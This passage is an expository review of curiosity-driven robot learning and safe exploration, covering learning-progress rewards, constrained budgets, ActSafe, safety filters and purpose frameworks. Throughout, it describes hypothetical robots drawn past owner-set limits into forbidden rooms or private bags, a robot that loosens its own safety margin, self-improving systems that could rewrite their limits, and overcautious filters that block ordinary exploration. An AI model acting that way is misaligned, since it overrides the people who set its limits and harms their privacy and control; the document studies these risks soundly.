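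To choose its next action, the robot lists some candidates, finds the region that each belongs to and chooses the one whose region has shown the most progress recently. It assumes that progress will continue at the same rate. Oudeyer and colleagues had the robot consider only the next reward to make the results easier to interpret. Such a robot wouldn't cross a dull hallway to reach an interesting room, but the same reward would work in a system that plans further ahead.

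The robot also takes some actions at random. Oudeyer and colleagues give a typical share of 35%, but their first simulated test used 15%. Random actions give the robot experience of regions it would otherwise neglect, but it chooses them without regard to limits. At one action per second, a 15% share is 540 random actions an hour. If one of them broke a vase, that would be an accident rather than unsanctioned exploration, but the designer would still have accepted the risk for the sake of learning.

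In the simulated test, a two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy and tried to predict the distance between them. It controlled its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it stop, and a third made it jump to the robot. After trying everything for about 250 steps, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, which was the easiest case to predict because the distance was always close to zero. It then switched to the stationary toy, where the distance depended on how the robot drove. It rarely chose the sounds that made the toy unpredictable. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the stationary case about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

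### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, hit or look at. It could turn its head, swing a foreleg to hit something, or crouch and bite. Five numbers controlled these movements, including the strength of a blow and the depth of a crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether the robot saw an object, had something in its mouth or had something swinging in front of it. The robot couldn't walk, and it wasn't programmed with the fact that biting only works on an object within reach.

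In the run described in detail, the robot began with random movements and then spent a while looking around. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at nothing, and later bashed in the same aimless way. After another period of looking, mainly around one of the objects, it began to bite the toy that it could bite. Finally, it learned to bash the toy that would swing, though nobody had rewarded it for either skill.

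Each run took nearly a day, so the team did only a few with the real robot. To get enough runs for statistics, they recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the set-up on them and ran IAC 200 times in that model. The simulated robot went through the full sequence, from looking to clumsy and then successful biting and bashing, in 34% of these runs. It reached a period of frequent successful biting in every run and a period of frequent successful bashing in 78%.

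This is good evidence that learning progress can move a robot from one activity to the next without a timetable. It is weaker evidence that learning progress keeps a robot within limits, because nothing on the mat was off limits. The robot typically moved on to activities that were harder to control. It had to set two numbers to look, three to bite and four to bash, one of which was the strength of the blow. If the experimenters had forbidden hard blows without preventing them, the robot would probably have tried them anyway as part of learning to bash.

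### A more reliable version

IAC was less dependable in harder settings. After splitting a promising region, it tended to explore only one of the halves, and with further splits it concentrated on smaller and smaller fragments. *R-IAC* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2009) changed the algorithm in four ways. First, the new version picks each region with a probability that rises with the region's progress, rather than always picking the one with the most. Second, it continues to measure progress in the larger regions after splitting them. Third, it splits regions where the difference in progress between the two halves is greatest. Fourth, 60% of its actions follow progress alone, 30% are random, and for the remaining 10% it picks a region by progress and then tries the action in it with the largest expected error.

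One test used a simulated arm with two joints and a one-pixel camera in a room. The front wall had a checkerboard whose pattern became finer from left to right, the ceiling flickered at random, and the other surfaces were plain white. R-IAC concentrated on the checkerboard, starting with the coarse squares and moving to finer ones. IAC avoided the ceiling but showed no clear preference for the checkerboard. Over 30 runs of each method, R-IAC predicted the camera's readings better than IAC, and the gap between them was larger than the gap between IAC and random movement.

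In another test, a simulated robot had a camera on one arm and could point it at its other hand, at a blank wall or at a window with randomly drifting clouds. The hand was the only thing it could learn much about. R-IAC kept the camera on or near the hand three times as long as the other methods did, while IAC did only slightly better than random movement.

These results complicate the claim that the learning-progress drive turns a robot away from what cannot be learned. The reward has that effect when the robot measures progress accurately, but the measurement depends on how the robot divides up its experience. IAC also measured progress, yet it made little difference to where the robot looked in the clouds test.

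### A limited appetite for each thing

Simple arithmetic gives the strongest case for learning progress. Let $E_0$ be the robot's error in some region before it has practised there, and $E_k$ its error after $k$ sessions. The reward for each session is the fall in error, so over $K$ sessions the total is

$$(E_0 - E_1) + (E_1 - E_2) + \dots + (E_{K-1} - E_K) = E_0 - E_K$$

Since an error can't be negative, the total can never exceed $E_0$. A robot whose error in the study starts at 0.40 can earn at most 0.40 there in total. By contrast, if static on a television always produces an error of 0.50, a robot rewarded for prediction error earns 50 from every hundred sessions.

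This cap makes penalties more effective. Suppose the error in a forbidden room starts at 1, each session there carries a penalty of 0.1, and the robot returns only if its last session reduced the error by more than 0.1. It can make at most ten visits, because an eleventh would require ten such reductions, which would take the error below zero. The visit-counting robot, with a first-visit reward of 1 and the same penalty, made 99 visits.

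Learning progress limits curiosity about each thing separately, and a home contains a great many things to learn. Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan (2013), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Real World Sensorimotor Skills with Developmental Constraints*, imagine a one-year-old with a book, who can learn to throw it into various boxes and to predict its letters, its taste, the noise it makes when torn and how it flies out of the window. Even with no objects around, the child could keep learning what its own body can do. Similarly, a robot that has finished with the study's door handle still has errors to reduce on the drawers, the papers and the lamp.

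### Four regions

Consider a robot that has already practised a little in four regions and could be given different rewards for exploring them. It has mastered the kitchen, and the television shows only static. It can still learn more in the hall, which it is allowed to enter, and in the study, which is off limits. The last two columns show how often the robot would choose each region if 30% of its actions were random and spread evenly across the four.

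| Region | Error before practice | Error after practice | Learning progress | Share of actions, IAC | Share of actions, R-IAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (mastered) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Television (pure noise) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Hall (learnable, permitted) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Study (learnable, forbidden) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 77.5% | 49.5% |

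An agent rewarded for prediction error goes to the television, where its error is largest, while an agent rewarded for learning progress goes to the study. IAC spends all its non-random actions in the study, and R-IAC divides them between the study and the hall in the ratio of 0.15 to 0.10. If the television is in a permitted room, the static keeps the prediction-error agent occupied there, so it commits fewer violations than an agent whose reward solves the noisy-television problem.

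If the error in the study had fallen only to 0.32, progress there would have been 0.08 and IAC would have chosen the hall. IAC doesn't include the ban in this calculation. But a ban that holds for a while affects later calculations, because the robot keeps practising in the hall until it has little left to learn there, while its forecasts about the study stay as poor as before. A limit therefore preserves the opportunity to learn as well as novelty. After enough practice in the hall, even modest progress in the study would be greater than any progress still possible in the hall.

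This example tests the reward without a penalty or a barrier. It shows that learning progress doesn't distinguish permitted from forbidden learning. It can't show how often real robots would face such a choice, which depends on what lies beyond their limits.

### The first visit

The example also assumes that the robot has already practised in the study, because a robot that has never been there has no errors to compare. A novelty reward avoids this problem, since an unvisited place earns the most by definition. A learning-progress reward has no set value for unvisited places, and Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that the robot has to explore an area a little before it can tell whether the area is interesting.

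In IAC, the robot can enter the unvisited study through a random action or because of the estimates that new regions inherit. The robot starts with a single region that covers every possible situation and only ever divides it, so even the study belongs to some region. When a region splits, both halves inherit the parent's list of errors. The robot expects fast progress in the study if its map groups the study with a hall where it is learning fast, but little progress if the map groups the study with the kitchen. R-IAC adds another route, because it can select a large region for its overall progress and then choose a random action anywhere inside it, including in a part that the robot has never tried.

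Rewarding learning progress has an advantage over rewarding novelty that its supporters could emphasize more. If the designer blocks random actions in the study and sets the initial estimate of learning progress there to zero, nothing in the reward draws the robot to that room. A designer who rewards novelty can't do the same without altering the visit count.

A learning-progress reward can also reverse the effect of a supervised tour. Showing the robot the study makes the room less novel, and so less attractive to a robot rewarded for novelty. With a learning-progress reward, however, a short tour may last just long enough for the robot's forecasts to start improving, which would make the study more attractive than before. To avoid this, the owner would have to either skip the tour or continue it until the robot had mastered the room.

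### Goals the robot can't reach

Later work applied curiosity to choosing goals rather than actions. Baranes and Oudeyer (2012) describe one such system, SAGG-RIAC, in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*. It picks a goal, such as a position for the robot's hand, and then works out how to reach it. One reason for the change is efficiency, since a robot that explores movements may learn ten ways to push a ball forward, while one that explores goals is more likely to learn to push it in ten directions.

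For an arm, the system scores each attempt by how far the hand ends from the goal, relative to where it started:

$$C = -\frac{D(\text{goal},\ \text{final position})}{D(\text{goal},\ \text{starting position})}$$

A perfect reach scores 0, and an attempt that ends further away than it began scores −1. The robot divides the space of goals into regions and measures how much the average score in each has changed over recent attempts. About 70% of the time, it picks a region at random, favoring those with more change, and chooses a random goal there. Another 20% of the time, it chooses a goal from anywhere in the space. Otherwise, it picks a region in the same way as before and chooses a goal close to one in that region on which it did especially badly.

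The robot also discovers what it can't do this way. Suppose it reaches for a lamp 2 metres away and always ends up 1.5 metres short. It scores −0.75 every time, so its competence at reaching the lamp isn't changing and its interest in that goal falls to zero. A time limit ends each failed attempt. In the largest goal spaces, the robot also gave up after several rounds of small exploratory movements had brought it no closer.

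Baranes and Oudeyer tested this with a simulated arm that had 15 joints and could reach less than a ninth of the goal space. Over 30,000 small movements, the robot came to choose most of its goals within reach. Early on, however, it chose almost only unreachable ones. Its regions of the goal space were still so coarse that some combined a small reachable area with a large unreachable one. Early successes in the reachable area gave such a region a high average score, which then dropped as failures accumulated. SAGG-RIAC also treats a drop in competence as interesting, so that the robot will return to a skill it has lost, for instance after damage to its body. The drop therefore led it to choose goals it could never reach.

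The cap on total reward doesn't hold for a system like this, because a region stays interesting as long as its scores keep rising and falling. A study door that the owner sometimes locks could have this effect, since each change in the robot's success rate would renew its interest in the door.

A door that is always locked should work much better. Baranes and Oudeyer explain that goals behind an obstacle bring little progress, so the robot mostly stops trying to reach them, but that a robot with a better planner might learn to go around the obstacle. The forbidden goal therefore offers little progress only while the robot lacks the skill to get past the barrier. Even then, the robot will occasionally try to reach it, because 20% of goals come from the entire space.

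The method learned well even when the goal space was about 100 times the size of the reachable area, but in larger spaces, up to 900 times that size, it did worse than random joint movements. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a human supervisor still has to set at least rough limits on the goals.

### Bounds that widen as the robot learns

The researchers who developed these systems have therefore never relied on learning progress alone. In 2013, Oudeyer and colleagues argued that a curious robot also needs an answer to the question "What should not be explored at all?" They were worried about wasted time, not about keeping the robot away from things that were off-limits. A robot has limited time to practice and can't sample every part of an unlimited world, even briefly. From the start of the Playground Experiment, the engineers limited the robot to a few types of movement, fixed the range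 of every setting and prevented it from walking.

Their preferred solution imitates how infants mature. Babies can't see fine detail at first, and they reach mainly with the torso and shoulder until they gain control of the elbow. The researchers call such restrictions maturational constraints. Designers can build them into a robot by gradually freeing its joints, sharpening its senses or widening the range of its goals.

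Baranes and Oudeyer (2011) tested this in *The Interaction of Maturational Constraints and Intrinsic Motivations in Active Motor Development*, using a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. The robot had to learn which leg movements, described by 24 numbers, would take it to a given position and heading. Its goals initially lay within a small sphere around its starting point. A "maturational clock" enlarged the sphere whenever the robot's overall competence levelled off after rising. In one version, the clock also widened the range of leg movements the robot could try.

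Each method had ten runs of 10,000 actions, followed by a test on 100 goals. The robot ended closer to its targets with bounds on both goals and movements than with unbounded SAGG-RIAC ($p = 0.0055$), and bounds on goals alone also helped. With both bounds, the robot explored a slightly smaller area but practised more thoroughly within it. Some of the benefit of restricting movements came from Baranes and Oudeyer, who had set those ranges by hand, based on the movements used most in an earlier run. The bounds on goals did not have this help.

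This is encouraging for operators because it shows that a restriction can speed up learning. But the full goal space was more than 25 times the size of the area the robot could reach, so the bounds mainly kept it from trying impossible goals. An operator's limit often rules out something the robot could learn, and the experiment didn't measure that loss. Maturational bounds are also temporary, although a designer could set the maximum value of this system's clock low enough that the goals never extend into the study. If the designer leaves it high, the robot gains access to the study by doing well elsewhere.

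### Would curious machines protect people?

Some people make a much stronger claim, that curiosity alone would make advanced machines safe for humans. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 1991 algorithm introduced the reward for improving predictions, has argued in talks and interviews that highly intelligent machines will be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least until they fully understand them. Elon Musk made a similar argument in 2023. In a television interview, he said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, since they are an interesting part of it. When he launched the AI company xAI a few months later, he said a "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side, because humanity is much more interesting than its absence.

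A later version of the Playground Experiment offers some support for the premise. Oudeyer and colleagues gave the robot the ability to make sounds and placed an "adult" robot nearby that imitated them. The learning robot first played with its movements one at a time, then bit and bashed the appropriate toys, and finally turned to making sounds at the adult robot. Exchanging sounds was harder to learn than biting or bashing, so the robot kept making progress at it for longer. People are harder to predict than a robot that imitates sounds, and a learning machine might find them interesting for a very long time.

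But the robot's interest in the toys on the play mat did not protect them, because it expressed that interest by biting and hitting them. The child with the book also learns something by tearing it. A reward for learning makes an agent interact with whatever it can learn from, and some of the most informative interactions are destructive.

The machine's interest in people may also end. Schmidhuber's own qualification allows for this, since a machine that fully understood people would have nothing more to learn about them. It would also lose interest in people so unpredictable that its forecasts never improved, just as it loses interest in television static.

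The best reply is that a far-sighted machine would preserve whatever it expects to learn from later. This is reasonable, but it requires a machine that plans for the distant future, and IAC maximizes only the next reward. Even a far-sighted machine would have a reason to protect only what it expected to learn from, and it might still confine or destroy those things, as biologists who find mice fascinating keep them in cages and kill them at the end of many experiments.

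Seeking learning progress may even lead a home robot past its owner's limits. The owner's letters, habits and conversations are among the most interesting things in the house, and they are also what the owner is most likely to want kept private.

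## The view that enforced limits can contain curiosity

Researchers who favour enforced limits restrict the behaviours that the robot may choose from, rather than changing the curiosity reward. Some of them argue that curiosity confined in this way helps a robot stay within its limits.

### A budget for violations

A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever the robot enters the study and 0 otherwise. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect over an episode and $J_c(\pi)$ the total cost. The agent then has to solve

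$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $d$ is the budget. With a penalty, it would instead maximise $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.

In the earlier example, a 10-point penalty failed because the study offered 20 points of intrinsic reward. With a budget of zero, a policy that enters the study is ineligible, however much reward the visit would earn.

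A budget above zero is much weaker than it looks because it applies to an average. Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks, has a usual budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy that uses 250 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the others meets it exactly. A household robot with a budget of 0.1 study visits a day could enter the study every tenth day. If the study were the most interesting room in the house, the policy with the most intrinsic reward would probably use up that allowance. The policy would count as safe even though every visit would be unsanctioned exploration.

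In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues object to average budgets for this reason and require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Since costs are never negative, this amounts to a budget of zero. A robot can meet this requirement for a forbidden room by leaving the door closed. The requirement is harder to meet when outcomes depend partly on chance, since a robot that handles glasses may have a small probability of breaking one.

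### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel developed an early method for limiting exploration without a list of forbidden places. Their agent could follow only $\delta$-safe policies, meaning that if someone recalls the agent at a random moment, it can return to its starting point with probability at least $\delta$. Finding such policies exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

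They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. The rover's exploration bonus was highest for places from which it could learn most about the height of the terrain. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the map, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
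| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the restricted rovers, those with looser requirements learned more, and requiring certainty that the rover could return would have ruled out exploration. A limit can therefore increase learning by keeping the agent out of traps, but making the limit stricter can reduce learning.

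This method protects the robot much better than it protects the people around it. A robot can look into a handbag and still return to its charging dock, so the return condition would allow it to look. Moldovan and Abbeel note that a designer can add a rule against leaving a predefined safe set, but then somebody has to define that set.

In another of their results, which influenced later work, the rover did as badly as the unrestricted rover when it planned with its average expectation of the terrain and ignored how uncertain that expectation was, even with a required probability of 0.98.

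### What ActSafe needs before it starts

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combined a curiosity reward with an enforced budget. Its algorithm relies on a known cost function, at least one policy that is already safe, and a model of the world that measures its own uncertainty correctly. Whether a designer can provide these depends heavily on the limit being enforced.

The cost function is easy to write for the study, which has coordinates, and for a maximum force, which a sensor can measure. It is much harder to write for "Do not look in people's bags." The function would have to distinguish a handbag from a bag of shopping that the owner wants unpacked, and specify whether rolling past an open tote with the camera on counts as looking. If it recognised handbags but not backpacks, ActSafe would treat looking in a backpack as permitted, and the unknown contents would make the backpack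 attractive to explore.

A safe starting policy is easier to find. As and colleagues suggest taking one from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations, and they consider safety unrealistic without such prior knowledge. For bags, a policy of keeping the robot's arms folded and its camera pointed at the floor would be safe but not very useful.

The model predicts what will happen after each action. For every prediction $\mu_n$ it also gives an uncertainty $\sigma_n$, and it is well calibrated if the true outcome $f^*$ satisfies

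$$|\mu_n - f^*| \le \beta_n \sigma_n$$

for every situation and at every stage of learning, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\beta_n$ sets the width of the margin. As and colleagues prove their guarantees for a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth functions to data and puts error bars on them. But these error bars concern how things move. A model could be perfectly calibrated about how a zip slides open and still be of no help in judging whether the owner regards the bag as private.

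### How curiosity enlarges the safe set

The safe set contains the policies that the agent's current knowledge shows to be within budget. To decide what belongs in it, ActSafe considers every model $f$ that still fits the data, which together form the set $\mathcal{M}_n$, and assumes the worst of them:

$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f)$$

In each episode, the agent chooses the policy in the safe set that will take it through the most uncertain situations. The intrinsic reward at each step is the size of $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ measures uncertainty that more data can remove, so television static should stop attracting the agent once the agent has learned that it is noise.

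The agent then updates its model and enlarges the safe set. A new policy $\pi$ joins if there is a policy $\pi'$ already in the set for which

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

$D$ measures how much more the new policy could cost, given how far its actions differ from those of the old one.

For example, a robot that wipes shelves might have a penalty limit of 10 for knocking against ornaments. It initially estimates that wiping slowly could incur a penalty anywhere from 2 to 8, and that wiping a little faster could add at most 4. The worst case for the faster stroke is therefore 12, so the robot may not use it. After some practice at wiping slowly, the robot narrows its estimate for the slow stroke to between 4 and 5. The worst case for the faster stroke is now 9, so the robot can tell that the stroke is within the limit, and may use it, without having tried it before.

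Curiosity can serve safety by helping an agent discover which other actions are safe. A robot rewarded only for clean shelves has no reason to study its slow stroke once the stroke is good enough, so it may never discover that a better one is also safe. Safe learning needs exploration aimed at expanding the safe set as well as exploration aimed at the task, As and colleagues argue.

After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe drops the intrinsic reward and maximises the task reward under the same cautious budget. As and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also proved that, after enough exploration, the final policy is nearly as good as the best one that the safe set can grow to include. Some harmless behaviour stays outside that set. For example, leaving a vase alone and carrying it firmly in both hands may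 both be safe, but if everything in between is risky, a robot that starts with the first may never reach the second.

### ActSafe in simulation

In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used two simple simulated machines, a pendulum with a speed limit and a pole balanced on a cart that had to stay near the centre. ActSafe incurred no cost over ten episodes of exploration. The same algorithm without the worst-case assumption incurred costs, as did OPAX, a similar exploration algorithm with no limits. However, ActSafe's caution led to a lower score on the task afterwards. In these tests, the planner enforced the budget by heavily penalising plans that were predicted to exceed it. A penalty can therefore work well when it applies to plans and the predictions are pessimistic.

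The next tests used Safety Gym tasks in which a robot had to navigate by camera. ActSafe measured uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks disagreed. It had far fewer violations than three established algorithms (LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag) but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

These results came after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations weren't counted, because a network with random initial settings can't yet predict danger. The warm-up was less than 5% of the training data, but for a household robot taking one step per second, it would mean more than 55 hours of unrestricted behaviour. The manufacturer would presumably do this in a laboratory, and the model would then need to remain accurate in a customer's home. In a similar test, As and colleagues changed the motors and the floor friction after 300,000 steps of simulated practice. Without its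 pessimism and its method for keeping plans under budget, ActSafe didn't always remain safe after the change.

ActSafe also did substantially better than Greedy, a version with no intrinsic reward, on all three tasks where reward was rare, and it exceeded its budget only once. On a similar task with the cart and pole, random exploration failed, and only the two methods that rewarded uncertainty learned anything useful. These results are good evidence that a curiosity reward remains valuable within a limit. However, curiosity has the most to offer on tasks like these, because an agent that seldom receives a reward for the task has little else to guide it.

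In one case, the limit sped up learning. ActSafe learned enough to do the cart and pole task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe reached the useful situations sooner because the limit left it less to explore. This advantage depends on the useful situations lying inside the limit.

Later algorithms are designed to avoid unnecessary exploration. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents one that reduces uncertainty only where the task requires it. This is efficient for a robot with a known task, but it defeats much of the purpose of open-ended learning, which is to learn more than the current task requires.

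Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that ActSafe may do its task badly while it explores. Their algorithm, SOOPER, works on the task from the start and has a cautious fallback policy. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to the worst cost it could expect from taking the action and then switching to the fallback. With a budget of 10 and 4 already used, it would take the action if that future cost were 5 and switch to the fallback if it were 7, ignoring the discount on later costs. SOOPER also lets the agent try risky behaviour inside its learned model, where it can do no damage. It outperformed other methods in simulation, and Wendl and colleagues also tested it on physical hardware.

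### Slippery floors and unfamiliar bottles

A robot can leave its safe set by chance, for instance by skidding, as well as through bad judgement. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) therefore require that every place the robot might end up is safe, not just its target. In a version for grid worlds, the robot must also have a way back that random events can't block.

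Their robot measures danger as it goes, so it doesn't need to know the cost function beforehand. It assumes that danger changes gradually. Suppose a bottle becomes unsafe when it tips by more than 18 degrees, pushing it at one point tips it by at most 6 degrees, and moving the point of contact by a centimetre adds at most 3 degrees. Any point within 4 centimetres of the first is then safe to try. The robot picks measurements that are likely to open a safe route to its goal, so here too it gathers information to find out what else is allowed.

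The table compares this method, S.S. Explorer, with an earlier one that did not account for randomness. In the last test, a simulated arm had to push its way past bottles of unknown weight.

| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Violated the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| Grid world | S.S. Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous movement | Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% |
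| Continuous movement | S.S. Explorer | 70.35% | 6.82% |
| Continuous movement | S.S. Explorer, relaxing when stuck | 88.47% | 9.88% |
| Bottles | Earlier method | 36.36% | 50.90% |
| Bottles | S.S. Explorer, assuming less noise | 81.8% | 3.64% |
| Bottles | S.S. Explorer, assuming more noise | 76.36% | 0% |

Shinde and colleagues also had a real robot arm push past crisp tubes weighted with rocks and foam, and it toppled none of them. The simulations show that a robot can explore unfamiliar objects by touch with few accidents, but that it succeeds less often when it is cautious. In the relaxed version, the robot lowers its own safety margin by 1% each time it runs out of permitted places to explore, down to a fixed minimum. An operator should know about such a setting, because it lets the robot loosen its own limit to keep exploring.

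The assumption that danger changes gradually is common in this field. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves its safety guarantee using the same kind of assumption, with a known maximum rate of change, as well as a safe starting area and reliable error bars. This is reasonable for tipping bottles, but the assumption of gradual change fails for bags. A camera may show nothing inside a bag until the flap moves by a centimetre, and then show everything, and no sensor gives a reading that rises as the robot gets closer to intruding.

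### Filters that block too much

A safety filter is simpler to add than a constrained learning algorithm because it only checks each action the robot proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. According to As and colleagues, a filter is convenient but can make exploration arbitrarily bad.

Oh and colleagues proved that if a learning algorithm would find the best policy without a safety filter, it will find the best safe policy with an ideal one. Their ideal filter intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. A robot carrying a full tray towards the stairs too fast to stop has already left this region, even though nothing has fallen yet. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the filtered agents committed no violations during training, and their final scores were at least as good as those of unfiltered agents.

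The two claims are compatible because Oh and colleagues consider a perfect filter and the agent's final performance, while As and colleagues consider filters in general and what the agent learns along the way. Oh and colleagues' proof also assumes a fixed reward, whereas curiosity rewards fade as the agent learns. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption, so a perfect filter would contain even a very curious robot, but the proof doesn't establish how much such a robot would learn.

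Real filters are often far from perfect. In *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Doan, Le and Ta (2025) examined a filter that relied on a safety critic, a learned estimate of how safe each action is. Their agent had to cross a grid containing lava and received a reward only at the far side. The critic marked an action as unsafe if it scored below the average for the agent's current position. Some action almost always scores below average, so the critic marked actions as unsafe even in the middle of an empty floor. The agent stayed near its starting point and earned no reward.

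Doan and colleagues fixed this by having the agent check whether its position resembled earlier dangerous ones and consult the critic only if it did. The agent then explored the whole grid and reached the goal. It stepped into lava more often than the overcautious agent, but much less often than agents without a safety mechanism. They ran each method only three times, and the results varied a lot on two of the three grids, but the cause of the original failure is clear from the critic's design. A bag detector that reacted to every soft object with an opening could similarly hinder a robot learning to fold pillowcases.

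### Limits on robots that improve themselves

Hard limits can work on physical robots when the job is narrow enough. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents improved the skills of two-armed robots by writing software, testing it on the machines and revising it. Before this began, the agents used feedback from people to set up a safe operating region for each task, automatic checks of success and a way to reset the scene, none of which they could change afterwards. If a robot left its region, the attempt counted as a failure and the scene was reset. Without further human help, the agents reached success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a cable tie.

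The fixed interface is a sensible precaution for a curious robot too, since a system that rewrites its own training code might otherwise rewrite its limits. But each permitted region was large enough for the task, so the limits excluded little that the robots needed to learn. The coding agents also had a set goal and no reward for curiosity. Ending an attempt after a robot strays is adequate on a workbench, but a robot that stops after looking into a bag has already seen its contents.

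### Limits that nobody can list

All these methods depend on someone having described the limit correctly. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that this is often impossible to do in advance in a home. They imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, so a filter that checks for collisions allows the movement, and the cord pulls the pitcher off the table.

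The papers that take this view present arguments and thought experiments rather than new tests, but they cite results from others, including tests of CORE, a system that works out rules from what a robot's camera sees and then enforces them. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures occurred because CORE misunderstood the situation or put the boundary in the wrong place, not because it failed to enforce a correct boundary. If this is typical, household robots would benefit more from a better understanding of what to enforce than from better enforcement.

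Even stopping, the obvious fallback, can be wrong. In another cited experiment, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by 5.3 degrees instead of 22.3. A filter that stops a robot at the study door therefore has to take into account what the robot is holding.

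Part of the difficulty is deciding who may set a limit. If a homeowner bans a robot from a room and a guest asks it to fetch something from there, the robot hears both instructions as ordinary speech. Tsai and colleagues propose that robots receive tasks and protections through separate inputs, so that a guest can request things but can't lift the owner's ban. This would help in such cases, where the instructions are clear and the only question is whose the robot should follow.

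For hazards like the cord, Tsai and colleagues recommend that the robot look from another angle or ask someone before it moves the lamp. In ActSafe, too, the robot learns more in order to find out what is safe. This approach doesn't carry over to bags, because the robot would have to look inside a half-open tote to find out whether it contains laundry or somebody's letters, and looking would itself violate privacy. Tsai and colleagues restrict their proposals to physical harm.

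The robot could ask its owner about each bag, or treat every bag it doesn't recognise as private. The second rule barely limits the robot's work as long as it applies only to bags in the hall. If the robot extended it to every closed container in the house, it could no longer put away the shopping.

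## The view that curiosity should be directed by the user's purpose

Enforcing a limit does not make the robot less curious about forbidden things. Some developmental roboticists would rather change what the robot is curious about, by giving it a general representation of what its users want and having it explore mainly what is relevant to that. If its owner wanted help in the kitchen, the robot would practise with pans and cupboard doors and have less reason to go into the study.

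Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues set out how this could work in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (2024; the latest version is titled *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*). They agree with much of the pessimistic view, and write that robots that set their own goals are by design the most likely to pick up behaviour that conflicts with what people want. Their examples of limits include not breaking objects and not interrupting people's conversations. They worry at least as much about wasted time, because a robot that explores everything may learn too little about anything its user needs. The framework is meant to solve both problems, but researchers have so far tested it mainly on wasted time.

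Much of this research belongs to PILLAR-Robots, an EU-funded project. ISTC-CNR, one of the Italian research institutes involved, has a project page, *PILLAR-Robots*, that lists planned demonstrations in food and agriculture, educational entertainment, and industry and retail.

### Needs, missions and goals

In this framework, a purpose is something that people want from the robot, stated without reference to a particular place. For example, the purpose "sort the fruit into containers" might lead to the goal of putting bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate in one shop, and apples in a pot in another. The robot similarly has general representations of what people want, which Baldassarre and colleagues call desires, and derives particular goals from them in each setting. The last level is the world itself, including the fruit. The person and the robot are aligned when their goals correspond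 to the same states of the world.

Designers build some desires, called needs, into the robot before anyone uses it. One need is to keep the battery charged. Another is curiosity, a desire to reduce uncertainty or improve skills. The robot learns its other desires, called missions, from instructions or examples, and it can create new missions that serve the ones it already has. In one of the paper's examples, the robot learns to open doors to get around the house, a skill that would work equally well on the study door.

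Each desire has a utility function that assigns a number to every situation the robot can represent. The number is positive for what people want and zero for what doesn't matter. The framework expresses a prohibition as a negative number, which creates an avoidance purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues only outline this part and leave a detailed treatment of ethical limits for later.

A general rule is attractive because it can apply to things its designer never thought of. A purpose such as "do not cause harm to living beings" could protect species the designer didn't know existed, and a rule about bags could cover backpacks even if the designer had only handbags in mind.

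### Teaching the robot a rule about bags

If an owner tells the robot, "Don't open people's bags," the robot must first turn this into a desire that matches what the owner meant. The owner may also have meant that the robot shouldn't look into bags that are already open. A designer could hardwire such a rule, but might not know what this owner considers private. The framework allows the robot to learn the rule from language instead.

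The robot could also learn from examples, by finding possible goals itself and having a person approve or reject them. This is a sensible way to learn how someone likes their fruit arranged, though it takes some patience. With bags, however, the robot would open one before the owner could object.

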